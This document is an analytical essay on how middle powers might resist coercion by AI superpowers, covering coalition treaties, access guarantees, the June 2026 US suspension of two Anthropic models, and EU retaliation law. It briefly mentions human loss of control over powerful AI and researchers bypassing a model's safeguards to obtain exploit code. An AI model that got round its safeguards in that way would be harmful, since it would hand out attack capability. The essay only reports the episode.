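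Neither case is a success for deterrence, since both aggressors attacked. Kuwait is evidence that a coalition led by a superpower can undo an attack by a much weaker state. A coalition against the United States would have no such leader. The United States might lead a coalition against China, but China would then see it as an ordinary hostile alliance, and the United States could exempt itself from the rule.

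### The Vassal's Wager

The most detailed plan for such a coalition on AI rests on a bleak view of what will happen without one. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI systems do most AI research, the state with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. It predicts that a race between superpowers will then end in one of three ways: the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage over every other state; people lose control of a powerful AI system, which leads to human extinction or permanent loss of power; or a state that is falling behind attacks the leader and starts a war between major powers.

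Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race and cannot stop it alone. They can side with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. The ally would have no recourse if the patron did not. The patron might, for example, have a 50% chance of winning, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 50% chance of respecting its ally's sovereignty. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, the chance of all four happening is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%.

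Those figures are invented, and the argument depends heavily on the claim that a lead in AI research becomes a decisive advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about disarming nuclear strikes count against that claim. If the patron still had to worry about other states' weapons, it would have some use for allies, and they would keep some bargaining power. The paper says the future is much harder to predict if AI progress levels off before AI can automate research. Even then, it expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of the middle powers' economies.

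The research group Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It too expects superintelligence to make the United States dominant, and suggests that the country could produce 99% of the world's output. But it thinks the United States needs Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to beat China, and that these allies should help it and bargain over the terms. The disagreement depends on whether a superpower would honour the bargain after winning, when its allies would have little left to withhold. If it would not, allies that helped it win would still be making the Vassal's Wager, even if they had negotiated better terms.

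### A draft agreement for middle powers

In December 2025 the group that made the Vassal's Wager argument proposed a treaty through which middle powers could try to stop any state from building superintelligence. The treaty would restrict research rather than coercion, because a state that had gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could ignore any penalty for coercing others. It would therefore do nothing directly about a cyberattack using today's models, or about a cut-off like the American one of June 2026.

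The authors leave compliance checks to a separate set of rules. They suggest Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. The middle-power agreement would pressure states into accepting such rules.

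Members would agree on red lines for AI research and decide in advance how to respond to each breach. One line might forbid training models above a certain size outside monitored data centres. From the start, members would also control exports of AI hardware and software to all non-member states and restrict imports of AI services from them.

Penalties would rise as a state did more dangerous research outside the verification rules. Members would begin with tighter export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the state off from their economies. In extreme cases they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. They would take each step together, so that the offender knew what to expect and could not single out whoever acted first.

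The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. According to the proposal, this is enough to put real pressure on a superpower, and middle powers could reach it without a superpower's support. The hope is that growing pressure would eventually lead one superpower to join. The others would then face pressure from that superpower as well as the coalition, and would have good reason to follow.

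The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade restrictions. But the United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate both, so neither is evidence that smaller states can impose trade rules on a superpower.

The import restrictions would also hurt the members. A Canadian bank that runs on an American model would have to give it up, which is the same harm Canada would suffer from an American cut-off. In return, Washington could no longer threaten the bank with a cut-off. The bargain is much better for a country that already has a substitute for the American model.

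### Why the number of members matters

Suppose a superpower retaliates against the coalition and does harm worth 60, spread evenly over n members. Each member also loses 2 in trade, and gains 8 if the coalition succeeds. Compared with having no coalition, membership is worth

8 − 2 − 60/n

to each member. It pays only if 60/n is no more than 6, so the coalition needs at least ten members.

| Members (n) | Retaliation per member | Lost trade | Gain from success | Value of membership |
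|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Each member breaks even when the coalition has exactly ten members. A country that expects only four others to join should stay out, even if it would gladly join a coalition of twenty. If every country expects so few others to join, the coalition never forms, although all of them would be better off in a large one.

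The rule for entry into force addresses this problem. A government that signs bears no burden until enough others have signed, and each signature shows the rest that they would not be acting alone. The authors expect this to let middle powers show their willingness before they antagonise a superpower or take on heavy burdens.

The coalition needs many more members if they doubt it will succeed. If members see only a 50% chance of success, the expected gain falls from 8 to 4. The share of retaliation can then be no more than 2, so the coalition needs 30 members instead of 10. Success also depends on which countries join, which the example leaves out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a partial coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. By this measure, Taiwan would add far more to a coalition than one would expect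 from its population or output.

### Countries that stay out and still benefit

A country may do best by free riding, which means letting others form the coalition while it stays out. In a coalition of 20, each member gains 3. An outsider gains the full 8 if the coalition prevents a dangerous race, because it avoids the lost trade and retaliation that members face.

The entry rule prevents free-riding only until the agreement takes effect. Suppose the agreement needs 12 members and has 11. The twelfth country gets 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 by joining and nothing by staying out, because the coalition can't form without it. A thirteenth country doesn't have this reason to join, because the coalition already exists.

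Trade restrictions are meant to draw in a country that is still outside the coalition. A country that joins a coalition of about 20 gives up 5, so it joins if it would lose more than that from the coalition's restrictions on outsiders. With about 30 members, a country gives up only 4 by joining, and the restrictions hurt outsiders more because a larger coalition closes more markets to them. Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the countries still outside.

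The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offers some evidence that trade penalties can draw states into an agreement. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States backed it, and industry soon had affordable substitutes. An AI coalition would start with neither advantage. Mexico, for instance, sells most of its exports to the United States, and would probably lose more from American retaliation if it joined than from the coalition's export controls if it stayed out.

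### American pressure on one member at a time

The membership example assumes that the superpower spreads its retaliation evenly, but it has no reason to do so. If it aims half of the retaliation, 30, at one member of a coalition of 20, membership is worth 8 − 2 − 30 = −24 to that country, which will want to leave. The superpower may only need to threaten this harm, and can then threaten the next member.

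The United States has used this method before. After Yemen voted in the Security Council in November 1990 against authorising force over Kuwait, an American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he would ever cast. Washington then ended its aid to Yemen, worth about $70 million a year. Today the United States could also offer rewards, such as access to its best AI models for the first country to leave a coalition.

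One author has conceded, in reply to an online critic, that the first version of the agreement does not deal with this problem, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, a country that leaves avoids the 30 in harm that the superpower threatens, and still gains 8 if the others carry on and succeed. The coalition would need a penalty of at least 32 to make staying the better choice. It would then be coercing its own member, with a larger threat than the superpower's, in order to protect states from coercion.

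Compensation would be far cheaper. If all 20 members, including the victim, shared the loss of 30, each would bear 1.5. The draft's rule that members escalate together makes it harder for the superpower to assign blame, but it does not spread the losses. Members would need a compensation fund with money in it before the crisis. The fund could make up for lost exports but not for the loss of an ally, and several likely members depend on American troops.

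The author's main answer is that the governments involved must be deeply convinced of the danger. Washington would find it hard to tempt leaders who thought that even the best outcome of the race would end their state's independence and put it under permanent American domination. That is probably true, but the coalition then depends on governments sharing a belief that experts dispute.

### A superpower willing to absorb the cost

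Even a united coalition may fail to deter a state that has enough to gain from crossing a red line. The inequality from the first section applies to a superpower making this choice. Suppose a decisive advantage is worth 1,000 to it and complete economic isolation would cost it 200.

| Superpower's situation | Chance of winning (q) | Penalty for holding back (a) | Response needed, (qV + a)/C |
|---|---|---|---|
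| Early, rival also stops | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| Early, rival keeps going | 10% | 150 | 125%, impossible |
| Late, rival also stops | 30% | 0 | 150%, impossible |

The threat of isolation works when a superpower is unlikely to succeed and can hold back without leaving itself at the mercy of its rival. It fails when success looks close enough for the superpower to accept isolation, or when success is unlikely but holding back would leave it at its rival's mercy. The coalition would therefore have to restrain the United States and China at the same time, and persuade each that it could restrain the other.

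The authors accept much of this. They argue that economic pressure may be enough if the agreement comes early, and that a superpower confident of success might put up with even total isolation. One of them adds that severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thinks has a good chance of working.

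Restricting chips is a better way to buy time than general sanctions, because a superpower without enough chips cannot simply decide to put up with the harm. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are all critical to the supply chain. But earlier analysis by the same authors predicts that the superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a handful of years, after which the coalition would lose its best tool. The United States has also recruited several of these suppliers. South Korea and Japan signed its AI supply-chain declaration in November 2026, and the Netherlands was expected to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

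The optimism about military deterrence is also hard to reconcile with that earlier analysis. It found that middle powers with nuclear weapons could not reliably deter a superpower's AI programme, because nobody could say exactly which piece of research had crossed the line and a government cannot carry out a nuclear threat in small steps.

### Force before an attack

Under the UN Charter a state may use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but only under a strict test. After British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A research programme that might produce superintelligence in two years, which its owner might then use against others, falls far short of that test.

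The nearest precedent, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak, is discouraging. Israel said it had acted in self-defence against a future Iraqi nuclear weapon, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. States have since claimed a broader right to self-defence against threats that are still developing, but these claims have not won general agreement.

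The coalition also cannot use a treaty to exempt itself from the UN Charter. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty between UN members. Members could consent in advance to inspections or raids on their own territory, but not on behalf of the United States or China. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty claims a similar right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Any plan to sabotage a rival's AI project has the same legal difficulty.

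The paper acknowledges that its measures depart from established custom. It argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which let rivals settle into a stable balance because each could destroy the other. If whoever automates AI research first gains a lead that no one can close, a state that waits for an armed attack will be unable to resist it. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but not evidence that the law already permits such force. Doubt about legality also weakens deterrence, because it gives hesitant members a respectable reason not to take part, and the target can expect some of them to use it.

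### The statement of September 2026

The closest governments have come to such a coalition is a joint statement led by Norway and Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at its launch. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories as arguably middle powers.

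The leaders ask companies to test their models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain "capability thresholds". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

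Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. All four can veto a Security Council decision. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico, reports that Italy and Poland did not sign either. It also reports that President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer a body within the UN but is willing to consider others, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN.

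Stubb hopes to bring the United States and China in, and argues that guardrails would benefit both. The middle-power agreement is also open to them, but it would penalise them until they joined.

| | Draft agreement, December 2025 | Joint statement, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Line that states may not cross | Red lines for AI research | Capability thresholds, not defined |
| Trade with outsiders | Controls on AI exports and imports | None |
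| Penalty for a breach | Rises from export controls to isolation | None |
| Use of force | Claimed in extreme cases | None |
| Action when a state crosses the line | All members escalate together | States meet |
| When it takes effect | At 20% of world output and population | It has no binding force |

The statement does not even call for AI research to slow down. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so it gives little sign of the deep conviction the draft agreement would depend on. Chatham House calls it "just a call to action", though one that may help middle powers build the networks they need to coordinate. For now it adds nothing to r or C, because no signatory has promised to act against a state that ignores it.

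Support has grown since the launch. About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting, and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. On 12 November Britain and Norway separately agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Hungary's technology minister urged the European Union on 1 December to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

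The draft agreement would not take effect even if all 20 countries on the launch list signed it. By a rough count, they have about 15% of the world's output but only about 6% of its people. Adding the rest of the European Union would raise their share of output to about a quarter, but their share of population to only about 9%. India, which signed the American supply-chain declaration in November, would alone bring the group above 20% of the world's population. Without India or China, reaching 20% would take Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

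## Agreements that guarantee access to AI models and chips

A country that depends on foreign AI can bargain for guaranteed access while it still has something the supplier needs. It can also agree with other dependent countries to retaliate together if the supplier cuts off access to extract concessions. The US government's decision in June 2026 to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models prompted much of the recent argument over both ideas.

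### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

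The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government feared that the workaround gave the public abilities like those of Mythos, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Citing its own tests, Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code.

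On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had also agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026).

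Those conditions all applied to Anthropic, and no published account mentions a demand on a foreign government. The suspension looks more like part of the government's dispute with the company than coercion. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

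Foreign governments still learned that they might lose access with little warning. Chatham House reports that the European Union (EU) negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, then lost that access within days. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. A president could use this existing power to demand a concession from an ally.

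The United States has already attached demands to other technology. According to *Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, it used its technological dominance to seek trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Alemanno writes in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* that judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court lost bank cards and digital accounts when the United States sanctioned them over the Court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals. The Court is not a state, but its case shows that American service providers will cut off a foreign institution's staff when the law requires it.

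### What a guarantee has to cover

Several researchers propose an exchange in which allies supply chipmaking equipment, chips, electricity and sites for data centres, and in return can buy the best American models on much the same terms as American customers. Chatham House advises middle powers to find one or two specialist niches and trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

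An ally would need a promise of access from the US government, not only from an AI company. The June order overrode whatever Anthropic had agreed with its foreign customers. It also applied to users by nationality, so a German company would have lost access even if the model had been running in Frankfurt. The US government could, for example, agree to give notice before any cut-off and to treat allied customers like American ones. But no foreign court could stop a later president from citing national security and breaking the agreement, so it would protect the ally only to the extent that breaking it would harm the United States.

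Chips need a different guarantee from models. If a government bans the sale of new chips, the buyer's installed chips keep running, and the harm builds up over years as they age and rivals buy better ones. If it bans access to a model hosted by an American company, work that depends on the model stops the same day. Stockpiling chips could protect a country against a sales ban, but not against losing access to a hosted model.

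### Forethought's plan for keeping access

Forethought's plan gives middle powers several ways to make it damaging for the United States to cut off their access to AI. The first is to offer AI companies secure sites for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The companies would gain a stronger position in disputes with Washington because some of their capacity would be abroad. A data centre takes years to plan and build, but once it is running, the host government can cut the power in minutes. This would first hurt the company and any local customers whose work runs there. It would affect the US government only if the site held a large share of the company's computing power, and that share would shrink as American companies built more data centres in the United States.

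Allies are also meant to use American AI heavily, so that companies would lose more revenue by cutting them off. This deterrent would take effect immediately, but the June suspension casts doubt on whether it would restrain the government. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, many of them American, and the Commerce Department's order cut all of them off for more than two weeks. Heavy use also increases the ally's own losses from a cutoff. A health service that has rebuilt its appointments, records and diagnosis around a single model may not be able to function without it, whereas a company can recover from losing a tenth of its sales.

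Forethought suggests that middle powers could also invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies, once these have gone public, in return for access guarantees. But shareholders cannot overrule an export order, and selling the shares in protest would mostly hurt the seller. The investment makes more sense as insurance. If American AI companies came to earn a large part of the world's income, a country that owned part of them would receive some of that income even while it was cut off, unless the US government froze its holdings.

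Forethought also wants allies to back American foreign policy, which would give the United States a reason to keep them strong. It wants them to build a relationship with China too, in case that fails. If the United States refused them its best models and China did not, they would stop sending chips and chipmaking equipment to America and sell to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what allied governments would now consider, but argues that they need an alternative because without one they can only ask for favours.

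Suppose, for example, that American models are worth 100 a year to an ally. Chinese models would be worth 70, but the ally would lose 20 in trade and military cooperation by switching, so its fallback is worth 50. It would then give up at most 50 a year to keep access to American models. If the American lead grows until Chinese models are worth only 40, the fallback falls to 20 and Washington can extract up to 80. An ally with no alternative might give up nearly all 100.

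| Value of Chinese models | Cost of switching | Value of the fallback | Most the ally would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| No Chinese access | – | 0 | 100 |

The gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium", largely determines how much leverage access provides. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially those that users can download and run themselves, would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He added that no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

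That is a serious weakness in the plan, because an ally could download a good Chinese model within hours but might lack the chips to run it for a whole economy. Redirecting chipmaking equipment to China would take much longer, and Washington could try to block it. American export rules already cover some equipment that other countries make with American technology (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

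Forethought accepts that a bargain based on supplies may not last once superintelligence arrives. It therefore adds two safeguards that do not depend on trade: American data centres that allies could disable, and superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other countries.

### American models in allied factories

Forethought hopes that access alone might keep middle powers prosperous. An AI model earns little without factories, workers, know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, the owners of those other assets should keep much of the gain.

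Leicht's plan for Europe builds on a similar idea. His *Forging a Pax Silica* argued that Germans would more readily accept making industrial components with American AI, in exchange for access, than a plan to build their own models. His later essay, "Alliance Engine", proposes closer ties between European manufacturing and American AI. European manufacturers would contribute data and expertise, American AI companies would contribute models, and governments would subsidise joint ventures and loosen rules on industrial data. Allies would earn part of the growth and "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return", in a passage quoted by the competition economist Cristina Caffarra. The American companies would keep the bargain because they would need European factories and data, as well as places to build.

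Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects nearly all of this. She calls it "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory." She mainly asks who controls the combined system once a factory and a model depend on each other, and she does not think a contract can settle that. She cites the precedent of cloud computing, which Europe let American companies run. By Alemanno's figures, those companies now hold about 70% of the European market, and European providers hold 15%.

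The cloud is a good precedent for her fear, since customers who moved their data to one provider found it costly to leave. The precedent is weaker for industrial AI, where some of the know-how stays in machines and people. But a manufacturer cannot take back data that an AI company has already used to train a model. The AI company may therefore need the factory most when they sign the deal and less afterwards, while the factory comes to need the model more. Joint ventures would give Europe lasting leverage only if the manufacturer could switch models more easily than the AI company could find another manufacturer. A government could insist on this by subsidising only ventures whose factories had shown in a trial that they could run on a rival model.

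Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and models. Her main objection in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) is to the assumption that Europe should give up almost anything for access to American models. Building its own would remove the dependence that makes cutting off access useful for coercion, but it would be slow and very expensive. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven large AI computing centres and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more.

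In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sets out the case for building models at home. If the best models matter greatly and the United States is unreliable, a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier. He writes that the evidence for both premises is growing, but he disputes the conclusion. In *Import Imperatives*, he warns against assuming that good models will always be available somewhere, but also against concluding that every country must therefore build its own.

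### Securing essential services first

Brookings proposes a more modest course, in which middle powers would pool money and expertise for hospitals, electricity grids, water systems, railways, ports and telecommunications rather than try to match the United States across the whole of AI. In these sectors, who operates a system and under whose law matters more than its price. Governments would commit to buying from one another's suppliers, which would give those suppliers large customers and data from real operations. The participants would use foreign models where that was safe and keep downloadable models as a fallback.

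This is deterrence by denial, applied to the services where a cut-off would put the most pressure on a government to give in. Hospitals and power stations cannot stop operating, whereas office workers can go back to last year's software. The protection also lasts longer than a bargain over supplies, because a hospital's system keeps working when American models improve. A growing lead would still matter if attackers could use the stronger models to break into systems that the weaker model could not defend.

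Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly supply tens of billions. It also expects Washington to object, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip exports or using security ties to discourage participation. Participants would still depend on American chips. For example, Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories with money from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

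The proposals differ most in how soon Washington would feel the loss and how well they would hold up as its lead grew.

| Lever | When the United States feels it | Who else pays | If the American lead grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting data centres | At once, if the host cuts the power | AI companies, local users | Weaker, if America builds enough at home |
| Heavy use of American models | At once, as lost revenue | The user, often more than the company | Weaker, since the user depends on them more |
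| Shares in AI companies | Slowly, if at all | The investor | Worth more, but only as insurance |
| Moving to Chinese AI | Days for downloads, years for equipment sales | The ally's trade and defence ties | Weaker, unless China keeps up |
| Joint ventures with factories | Months | The factories | Depends on who can switch partners |
| Own systems for essential services | Not at all | Taxpayers | Holds, if the systems remain good enough |

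### Retaliating together

A single ally has few goods that the United States could not do without, but several allies together have more. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests that middle powers pool their strengths in the AI supply chain and bargain for access as a group, which would cost far less than a $500 billion attempt to build their own frontier AI. The political scientist Victor Cha had worked out a related idea in detail in *Collective Resilience*, a 2023 article in *International Security*. He was concerned about China, which had restricted trade to punish a series of countries after political disputes.

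Cha proposes that these countries promise in advance to restrict exports to China if it coerces any one of them. To find out whether this threat would hurt China, he looked for goods where the countries it had targeted supplied more than 70% of its imports. These goods came to roughly $47 billion a year, only about 2% of China's imports, but Cha's measure is meant to show how hard a good is to replace. A cheap chemical that a factory cannot get elsewhere gives its supplier more leverage than a much larger trade in soybeans, which other countries also grow.

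Australia's experience supports the measure. After the Australian government called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. It did not restrict iron ore, Australia's largest export to China, because Chinese steelmakers got more than half their imported ore from Australia. China's dependence on Australian ore protected that trade but did not stop China from punishing Australia in other ways. Cha's remedy is to threaten China's supply of iron ore if it restricts goods such as barley.

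As with other coalitions, the harder part is getting countries to bear losses over someone else's dispute. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* observes that most American allies said nothing when the United States imposed 50% tariffs on Brazil in response to the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil had no pact with them, so their silence does not prove that a pact would fail, but they showed little sign of wanting one.

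Cha's method also needs to change before anyone can use it against the United States over AI. Trade statistics would show what America imports directly, but much of what its AI industry depends on goes to other countries first. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Many of these machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, where factories use them to make chips and memory for American companies. Dutch exports to the United States therefore understate the Netherlands' leverage. A useful measure would trace each part through the supply chain and estimate how long American data centres could keep expanding without it.

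By that test, Taiwan has the most leverage. It makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a stoppage would hurt American companies within months. A ban on new Dutch chipmaking machines would take years to reduce output because existing ones would keep working. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But Taiwan relies on the United States to help it resist China, so it could hardly cut off American supplies to protect Europe's access to a model.

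### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has a law for joint retaliation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, while China was blocking Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. It came into force on 27 December 2023. The law defines economic coercion as a foreign state using or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision that is theirs to make. It can therefore apply before a threat is carried out.

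The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments sit, to confirm the finding, normally within eight to ten weeks. The Council decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. The Commission then tries to negotiate an end to the pressure. If talks fail, it can impose countermeasures with the backing of a committee of member states, and it normally has up to six months to judge whether they are justified. If every stage takes its full time, the process lasts about a year.

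The countermeasures can be severe, including tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and investment, and the suspension of some intellectual property rights. Members do not have to find a new legal basis during a crisis, which is an advantage over the coalitions in the previous section.

The EU had not formally started the procedure against anyone by the end of January 2026. In July 2025 it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports without using the instrument. It came closer to using it the following January, when President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to press for the purchase of Greenland, and France called for the EU to act. Trump dropped the threat four days later, after talks with NATO's secretary general. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed, but share prices had also fallen and the EU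 had ordinary tariffs ready, so it is hard to tell from this episode what the instrument added.

### A cut-off with a demand attached

The June suspension would not have qualified, since nobody asked the EU for anything. ECFR's *Get over your X* describes a hypothetical case in which Washington requires licences for AI chip exports and exempts the EU only if it drops its rules on American digital companies. A similar case would be harder if the United States also cut off its best models, made the demand in private, and publicly blamed a security flaw.

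The demand would bring the case within the EU's law. But the Commission must also consider whether the foreign state has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise. After June 2026, a claim that a model's safeguards were flawed would be plausible. Although the EU would know it had received a demand, governments afraid of a wider trade war could still say the evidence was unclear and ask for more time.

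Europe would also have to choose countermeasures that did not hurt it more than they hurt America. Restricting American cloud services would hurt the European companies that depend on them. Excluding American suppliers from new public contracts would do less damage in Europe but also put less pressure on Washington. Restricting exports of chipmaking equipment would hurt the American AI industry slowly, and mostly through its effect on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments had no part in the dispute. A pact on Cha's model would involve those governments in the decision beforehand and could allow the members to threaten to withhold Taiwanese and South Korean chips and memory as well.

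The EU may give in before any of these measures takes effect. Suppose it would lose 10 units a month from the cut-off and 60 in total from giving in. If countermeasures take 12 months to impose and Washington backs down two months later, the EU would lose 140 by holding out, so it gives in. Either faster countermeasures or back-up models could reverse that choice. If members had agreed on their response in advance and could impose it after one month, the EU would lose 30 by holding out for three months. If countermeasures still took 12 months but back-up models for essential services cut the monthly loss to 4, it would lose 56 by holding out for 14 months.

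Both results depend on the countermeasures eventually making Washington back down. If the US lead in AI had become valuable enough for Washington to bear them indefinitely, even the back-up would only postpone the choice. After 15 months, the EU would lose more by holding out at 4 a month than by giving in, so by then it would need better models of its own or another supplier.

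## Neutrality and staying outside the blocs

A state that joins an alliance, a coalition or a supply bargain takes a side and accepts the enemies that come with it. A state can instead stay out and try to give nobody a reason to coerce it. The strictest way to do this is permanent neutrality, a legal status under which a state undertakes to stay out of every future war and to avoid peacetime alliances that might pull it into one. Switzerland has had this status since 1815 and Austria since 1955. Non-alignment is only a policy, so a government can drop it without breaking a legal promise, as Finland did when it joined NATO in 2023 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hedging means joining both sides' arrangements, as Kazakhstan did in 2026 with the rival American and Chinese AI initiatives.

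Neutrality deters mainly by lowering V, what a coercer stands to gain. If a neighbour trusts that a state will never host a rival's troops, it has no need to seize the territory first. A neutral state that banks both sides' money or carries their goods may also be more useful to them left alone than conquered, since an invasion would end the service. A neutral state has no allies to raise r, so it must rely on its own army to lower q, the chance that an attack succeeds.

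### Belgium in 1914 and Switzerland in the Second World War

In an 1839 treaty, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Germany nonetheless planned to attack France through Belgium, because the French had fortified their border with Germany. On 2 August 1914, Germany demanded free passage for its army and promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium had 12 hours to answer, and refused. German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war the same day.

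Deterrence failed even though Britain kept its promise to defend Belgium. The route through Belgium was worth a great deal to Germany, whose generals expected to defeat France before Britain's small army could make much difference. Belgium's neutrality did not reduce V, because Germany wanted the land itself. Its defences did not reduce q by much, because heavy guns broke the forts at Liège within two weeks.

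Switzerland was better placed. It called up about 430,000 soldiers in 1939 from a population of roughly four million. After France fell in June 1940, German staff officers drew up plans to invade. The Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, withdrew his main force into the Alps and prepared to blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, which carried German coal to Italy. Switzerland also bought German gold worth about 1.2 billion francs, which gave Germany money it could spend abroad.

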